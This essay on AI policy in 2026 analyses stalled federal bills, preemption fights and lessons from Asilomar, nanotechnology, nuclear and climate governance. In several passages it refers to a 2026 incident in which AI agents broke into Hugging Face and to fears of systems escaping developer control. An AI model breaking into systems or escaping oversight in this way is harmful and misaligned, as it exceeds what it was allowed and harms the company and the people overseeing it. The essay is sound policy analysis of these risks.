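| Chip export controls | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China | Under negotiation for the annual defence bill |

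The two measures with the best prospects had little to do with frontier safety. One responded to complaints about electricity bills. The other, on chip restrictions, gained support from a scandal over Nvidia's links with China, and House leaders of both parties wanted the restrictions in the final defence bill.

The FRONTIER Act stalled over preemption, as the recombinant DNA bills had in 1978. The original version would have barred states for three years from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, called three years "a lifetime in AI". After the election Trahan had less reason to compromise. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal rules would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to it by 1 December. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование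 ИИ* (2026), he hoped to get the summer's legislation through the House before the new Congress met on 3 January. The legislation would establish CAISI by law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

Democrats will control the agenda from January, but with 56 senators they need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. The National Law Review predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first. It says many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections, partly because Democrats disagree among themselves about licences, liability and taxes.

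### What 2023 contributed

Some of this is fairly easy to trace to 2023. The EU can now fine developers under rules that negotiators settled in December 2023. CAISI is the organisation that the Commerce Department announced during the Bletchley summit. The threshold of 10^26 operations went from Biden's order into SB 1047, then into the California law, and now appears in the FRONTIER Act. Several models have crossed it since 2023. The safety frameworks that California requires, and that the FRONTIER Act would require nationally, began as documents that a few companies wrote voluntarily. In September, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that builds on one they introduced in November 2023.

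Other measures would almost certainly have come anyway. The local votes on data centres and the electricity bill respond to construction that had hardly begun in 2023. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

Incident reporting and shutdown requirements are harder to classify. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to turn a model off, so that idea was already in circulation. But any legislator might think of requiring an off switch and incident reports after agents have broken into a company. In 2024 Leicht argued more generally that raising awareness early had limited value, because dangerous AI would probably cause some medium-sized harm first, and that harm would get politicians' attention by itself. The events of 2026 support his argument. Congress would surely have held hearings about the Hugging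 Face break-in even if nobody had signed an open letter in 2023.

The earlier work probably influenced what legislators proposed more than whether they paid attention. Within months of the first incidents, most of them had a threshold, a list of duties and a federal testing body to build on. The value of that head start is still uncertain because no federal safety law has passed. It is easier to see at the state level, since California's rules were in force six months before the break-in.

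Lawmakers who backed AI safety bills in 2024 also remain active. Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the bill to establish the safety institute in law, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Wiener, whose bill Newsom vetoed, won a House seat in November on a platform that includes federal safety standards, independent verification and whistleblower protection. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help investigate incidents.

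## Where the comparisons with AI break down

In October 2026, a few weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, Fountain (2026) looked back at the biologists of the 1970s in an American public radio story, *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*. The story describes the AI race as a collective action problem, in which no company wants to slow down unless all of them do. The biologists faced a similar problem before Asilomar, and they managed to pause their work together.

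People have used Asilomar as a model for AI since at least 2017. That January, the Future of Life Institute invited researchers and executives to the same conference centre, where they drew up 23 voluntary principles for AI. The institute cited them in its 2023 letter calling for a pause.

Writers who cite Asilomar disagree about its lesson. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats it as evidence that careful controls need not hold back science. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) prefers the example of Cambridge's citizens' board and proposes similar assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the Asilomar model because it lets the people who build a technology decide which of its problems count and leaves everyone else to react. They think the Future of Life Institute repeated this fault and strengthened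 industry's control over AI policy. Their criticism fits the 2017 principles better than the 2023 letter, which asked for new regulators and legal liability and was ignored by the companies.

Some of the original organisers had doubts long before 2017. Blue and Hogan describe a reunion in 2000, attended by many of them, where participants concluded that the model no longer suited even biotechnology. Opinions had polarised, and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to govern themselves. The dispute over GM food had also shown that promises of safety did not address people's commercial and ethical objections.

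### What the comparative studies claim

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, examines four technologies whose governance influential people already wanted to copy for AI. Vermeer suggests which kind of AI each analogy might suit instead of choosing a single best one, because nobody knows how expensive or dangerous future systems will be.

| Precedent | How governance turned out | Where it might apply to AI |
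|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Ten states have built weapons, though dozens could have | Dangerous, expensive AI that needs hardware inspectors can track |
| The Internet | Private bodies set standards by consensus, after early government funding | AI that poses little risk |
| Encryption | Export controls weakened security and probably cost American firms business | A warning against relying on control of software that anyone can copy |
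| Genetic engineering | Scientists agreed on a pause and then on rules | Dangerous AI that is cheap to build |

Vermeer says genetic engineering resembles AI because researchers themselves point out the dangers and private developers look to national and international bodies for guidance. But biologists work with cells and patients, which are easier to monitor than software. He also thinks recombinant DNA researchers broadly agreed on the risks, whereas AI researchers do not, and concludes that a pause on AI is unlikely to succeed without such agreement.

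Vermeer's evidence includes a later biological moratorium that went badly. CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool developed by 2013, made it practical to make changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit. Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of the first edited babies, and later went to prison for it. When some scientists then proposed a worldwide moratorium, other leading scientists opposed it. Vermeer's explanation is that the biologists of 1975 were a small group discussing a narrow safety question, while editing embryos raised ethical questions and involved far more people. The 2023 letter on AI covered propaganda, jobs and the loss of control over civilisation, so it was closer to the embryo debate.

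In The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and a co-author draw a more hopeful lesson from nanotechnology. They credit its success partly to early discussion with people outside the field, including activists, social scientists and educators, and they complain that AI policymakers mostly consult company heads and technical experts. Maynard advised one of the main projects on nanotechnology's risks, so he knows the history well but has a stake in it. The causal claim is doubtful. Nanotechnology may have avoided a backlash simply because few people were paying attention.

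*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who studied nanotechnology, argues that the field succeeded after the public picture of it proved wrong. The public expected tiny robots, which nobody built, but chemists produced the particles in vaccines and the quantum dots (crystals whose colour depends on their size) in television screens. Companies could then drop the word "nano" and keep selling the products. AI companies would find it harder to drop their label, because the public pictures AI as a chatbot that seems to think, and that chatbot is the main product. The essay also counts computer chips as a success for nanotechnology, and a definition that broad makes success almost certain.

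Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents*, drew six lessons for AI from the literature on emerging technologies. Their recommendations include involving civil society as well as business, putting social benefits first and using science diplomacy to support international cooperation. The advice is reasonable but too general to help a government choose between two bills. They also wrote before ChatGPT, when AI policy had far fewer organised opponents.

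An essay in Resources compares AI with climate change, starting from the economist Martin Weitzman's argument about unlikely catastrophes. If each tenfold increase in severity makes an outcome only five times less likely, each step up adds twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the worst outcomes dominate the calculation. The essay concludes that even a small chance of disaster from AI justifies acting now. The same reasoning would have justified expensive precautions against grey goo, which officials ignored without any known harm. The argument is persuasive only if there is independent reason to think that the catastrophe is possible and that the proposed policy would make it less likely.

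### Evidence about the danger

Researchers warned about both recombinant DNA and AI before the harm they feared had occurred. Some early fears about AI also shrank, as fears about recombinant DNA had. Reassuring studies of whether chatbots could help people make pathogens played a role somewhat like that of the 1977 Falmouth workshop on recombinant DNA.

Later evidence was reassuring about recombinant DNA but less so about AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Berg wrote in 2008 that none of the countless recombinant DNA experiments done in the 33 years since Asilomar had been a hazard to public health. The Hugging Face break-in came only a little over three years after the AI pause letter. It was not a public-health disaster, the kind of harm Berg meant, but the biologists never had an equivalent incident.

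Reassuring evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. In 1977 specialists judged that K-12 bacteria were unlikely to cause an epidemic, and that judgement still applied in 1981 because the bacteria were much the same. AI companies replace their best models every few months, and a test of one model is only weak evidence about the next.

Vermeer probably overstates how much the biologists agreed. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Loke notes that James Watson and Stanley Cohen voted against Asilomar's recommendations. Cohen had helped invent the recombinant DNA technique. Scientists with his standing could object and still accept the result, because the rules mostly delayed their experiments and did not threaten a company's existence.

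### Whether the technology arrived

Nanotechnology had a spectacular version, self-copying assemblers, and an ordinary one, very fine particles. AI's spectacular version is superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, and its ordinary version is the chatbots and software agents already on sale.

Early demonstrations made the spectacular version of each technology seem closer. According to the nanotechnology essay, two IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, which took 22 hours at a temperature close to absolute zero. At that speed, placing the 64,000 atoms of a cube 10 nanometres wide would take more than four and a half years. The 20 years in Joy's forecast passed without anyone building an assembler.

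AI developers did build the systems people warned about in early 2023, at least as the pause letter defined them, since many later models have been more powerful than GPT-4. Several have also passed the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's order.

People who fear extinction from superintelligence are still warning about something hypothetical, as Joy was, but they have better reasons than he had to think it is getting closer. Molecular electronics did not lead towards self-replicating machines, whereas AI companies are directly trying to build more capable general systems and regularly succeed.

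### Who controls the technology

Fairly few organisations could do the most advanced work in both cases. Loke cites the astronomer Martin Rees's view that a voluntary agreement was easier in the 1970s because the field was small. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest AI models, so on numbers alone they ought to find it easier to agree than 150 biologists did.

Most of the biologists covered by the Asilomar recommendations depended on government grants, so NIH could make the recommendations a binding condition of funding within 16 months. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. A similar grant condition for AI would mainly bind universities, which cannot afford to build the largest models.

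NIH could not force companies to follow its rules, so they complied voluntarily. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, points out that company representatives attended Asilomar, so commercial interests were present from the start. In the 1970s, though, companies did little of the research, and they had good reasons to seem responsible. AI companies do most of the important work in their field, and any company that followed voluntary rules would lose some of its lead if its competitors broke them.

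AI developers also publish less. Quartz reported that OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. The experts who revised their view of the E. coli strain K-12 could draw on a large public literature about it, but outside experts often cannot examine a leading AI model without the developer's permission.

The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 could stop their own experiments, but Hinton and Bengio have no authority over OpenAI's experiments. Altman has that authority, but he also has investors and competitors to consider. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) contrasts the scientists who used to warn about new techniques with the technology magnates who do so now. This is only partly right, since Hinton and Bengio are scientists and have warned about AI for years.

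Governments have some control over hardware. Training a very large model takes many specialised chips, and officials can track these chips and restrict their export. Vermeer therefore thinks the nuclear precedent might suit expensive AI better than the genetic one. He warns that this control would weaken if people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

### Money and speed

Governments and investors expected both nanotechnology and AI to transform the economy. Clinton started the National Nanotechnology Initiative with about $500 million, and an official 2002 forecast put the nanotechnology market above $1 trillion by 2015.

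Much more money is spent on AI, and most of it is private. The nanotechnology essay gives the highest estimate of the initiative's total funding since 2001 as a little over $45 billion, with a request for $2.2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. In 2025 alone, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of roughly $400 billion, much of it in data centres for AI. That is almost nine times the nanotechnology total. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies' figure includes ordinary cloud computing and the government's leaves out private research on nanotechnology, but the gap would still be very large after any reasonable correction.

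Public money also let nanotechnology develop slowly. The programme could survive the failure of its most exciting promises because nobody expected it to repay investors within a few years. Investors in AI expect returns sooner. If they stopped believing the most ambitious forecasts, spending could collapse and political attention might fall with it, which is not how any of the three earlier episodes ended.

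Spending on this scale has also made AI develop faster than regulators can work. The OECD was slow to publish test guidelines for nanomaterials, but the guidelines were still useful because the materials had changed little. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. That is fast for a new law, but companies had replaced their leading models several times by then.

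### Everyday contact

People use nanotechnology every day without noticing, in sunscreens that contain nanoparticles and televisions that contain quantum dots. Only a few laboratories used recombinant DNA when Cambridge debated it in 1976, and it later reached the public mostly as medicines such as insulin.

People who use a chatbot know they are using AI. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. By contrast, 49% of Americans in the 2008 Hart survey had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology.

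If Downs was right that daily reminders keep people interested in a problem, AI risk may not again get as little attention as it did in early 2025. But everyday use can also make a technology seem harmless. Someone who uses a chatbot to fill in a tax form learns little about whether a more powerful system might escape its developer's control.

For data centres, energy policy is a better guide than biotechnology. The Resources essay describes local opposition to pipelines, fracking and solar farms, and cites a report that such opposition had stopped or delayed about $156 billion of data-centre investment. It argues that communities accept projects more readily when they have a say and get jobs or tax revenue. But a developer could win local support this way without making any AI model safer.

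### Rivalry between states

Countries also competed over the earlier technologies. Drexler compared failing to develop advanced nanotechnology to unilateral disarmament, and opponents of cap-and-trade asked why Americans should pay to cut emissions if China and India did not.

Asilomar took place during the Cold War, and Vermeer notes that five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus. But the consensus covered laboratory safety and did not address the military rivalry. By then the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop biological weapons, partly with genetic engineering, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Vermeer's claim that recombinant DNA, unlike AI, did not have both civilian and military uses depends on treating biological weapons as a separate subject.

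Civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in AI than in recombinant DNA research, because the same general-purpose model can write business software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the talks on testing models. American officials regularly cite competition with China as a reason to avoid strict rules. In 1976, hardly anyone argued that laboratory safety rules for recombinant DNA research would help the Soviet Union overtake the United States.

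Restraint by one country is also easier to defend for carbon emissions than for AI. If the United States emits one tonne less of carbon dioxide, the atmosphere usually contains less of the gas than it otherwise would, even if other countries do not follow. An American AI company that stops training a dangerous model may achieve nothing if a rival builds a similar one six months later, though the delay might still give researchers time to improve safety.

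AI policy may face two problems that the biologists had little reason to worry about. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that other countries might see an AI treaty that protects one country's lead in the same way. Another models technology races and finds that investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

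### Events that make a risk plausible

Loke considered 20 possible cases of private groups trying to govern a technology themselves and examined six of them in more depth. The two most successful were Asilomar and the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign of 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Loke found that events had made the danger seem plausible in the successful cases, and that nanotechnology, where self-governance failed, largely lacked such events. Loke scored each case after one or two hours of reading, and warns that the scores are subjective and the causes hard to separate.

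The successes of Asilomar and Szilard are weaker evidence than they first appear. The main trigger for Asilomar was a demonstration by Berg and others that the technique could work, and no accident had preceded it. The war made a German bomb more frightening but did not show that anyone could build one. Hatz also cites a study that describes Szilard's success as limited or ambiguous at best.

Scientists have since stopped a line of research without any such event. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* describes "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and antibiotics might not kill them. In December 2024, researchers in the field publicly urged their colleagues never to create such organisms, and the column reports that they have held to this.

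The column credits the success to five conditions: the researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, their community was small, no commercial money had arrived, no state was competing to get there first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. It argues that AI meets none of them. One success cannot prove that all five are necessary, and Asilomar succeeded even though companies were already interested. But when few people have money or national prestige at stake, a sufficiently convincing argument can evidently persuade researchers to stop without an accident.

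Some dramatic events also set back policy, as the BP explosion did when it damaged the Senate's climate compromise. The ozone hole was more useful to supporters of a treaty because it involved the harm they wanted to prevent and they had a specific group of chemicals to restrict.

The 2026 incidents had a similarly clear connection to one policy, containment rules. They were less useful to people who wanted a long pause or protection from extinction, because a break-in at a software company does little to show that either is needed.

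Loke's other conditions are only partly present for AI:

- Prominent scientists support restraint, and only a few companies build the leading models.
- The threat of government action was weak in September but has been stronger since the elections.
- Biologists relied on journals and funders who could reject dangerous work. AI companies can release a product without either, and their closest equivalents, the suppliers of chips and computing power, make money when companies train more models.

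Loke suggested that advocates might get more attention for catastrophic risks by linking them to present problems such as privacy and bias. The successful cases do not really support this, since they involved war and fear of new diseases. The break-in was also a present problem, but it had the advantage of resembling, on a small scale, the loss of control advocates had described.

In 2024, Vermeer thought a pause might become possible if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks. The break-in was probably too small to test this, and voters' anger in November was mostly about other things.

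### One mechanism at a time

Historical comparisons can be useful even when the technologies are very different. Hatz found that researchers often use nuclear history to describe a strategic problem more precisely, to learn what will not work for AI, or to get ambitious proposals heard.

Counter-mobilisation was also similar, although carbon dioxide and software have nothing in common technically. The opponents of both cap-and-trade and SB 1047 stayed organised after they had won.

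The political funds and lobbying campaigns against AI rules are already visible without the climate comparison, but the climate case shows how long such opposition can last. Opponents of the climate bill were still influential 16 years after it failed, long after most people had forgotten it. But much of their strength came from the Republican Party, and Republicans are divided on AI, as they were over the attempts to override state laws.

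Vermeer's encryption example is useful in the same limited way. Until around 2000, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so designers included deliberately weak versions for foreign users. Many years later, security researchers were still finding dangerous flaws caused by these weak versions. AI models differ from encryption products, but a government that made companies sell a weaker model abroad should consider who else might rely on it.

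A writer can still misuse this approach by choosing whichever mechanism supports the conclusion they want. Companies fought cap-and-trade, but the main CFC producers came to support the ozone treaty. Choosing between these precedents requires knowing whether companies expect to profit from the rules. AI developers might welcome one national standard in place of fifty state ones, as Harvard did in 1978, but still oppose an agency that could block their products.

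### What carries over from each episode

The recombinant DNA case supports the view that officials can quickly turn experts' advice into binding rules when they already control something researchers need. For AI, this might be government contracts or access to advanced chips. The case does not support the hope that competing companies will observe a pause, as biologists once did, or that AI will look safer with experience, as gene splicing did.

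Nanotechnology remains a good guide to policy on ordinary uses of AI. The FDA already reviews medical software, and existing discrimination laws cover hiring decisions even when a computer helps to make them. Existing agencies could therefore absorb much of AI policy, as they did nanotechnology policy. Nanotechnology is a poor guide to the most capable general-purpose models, because a model that writes poetry, diagnoses diseases and breaks into computers has no obvious regulator, whereas a nanoparticle in a sunscreen falls under the cosmetics regulator. The fact that molecular assemblers have not arrived also doesn't make superintelligence any less likely.

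The cap-and-trade campaign is still a strong reason not to mistake agreement in polls for votes, and not to expect opponents to stop campaigning after they win. But the politics of household costs are different this time. The climate bill would have raised electricity prices, so its opponents could promise to protect families. Many voters now blame data centres for higher bills, so supporters of regulation can make that promise. Frontier safety rules lack this advantage because they would not lower anyone's bill.
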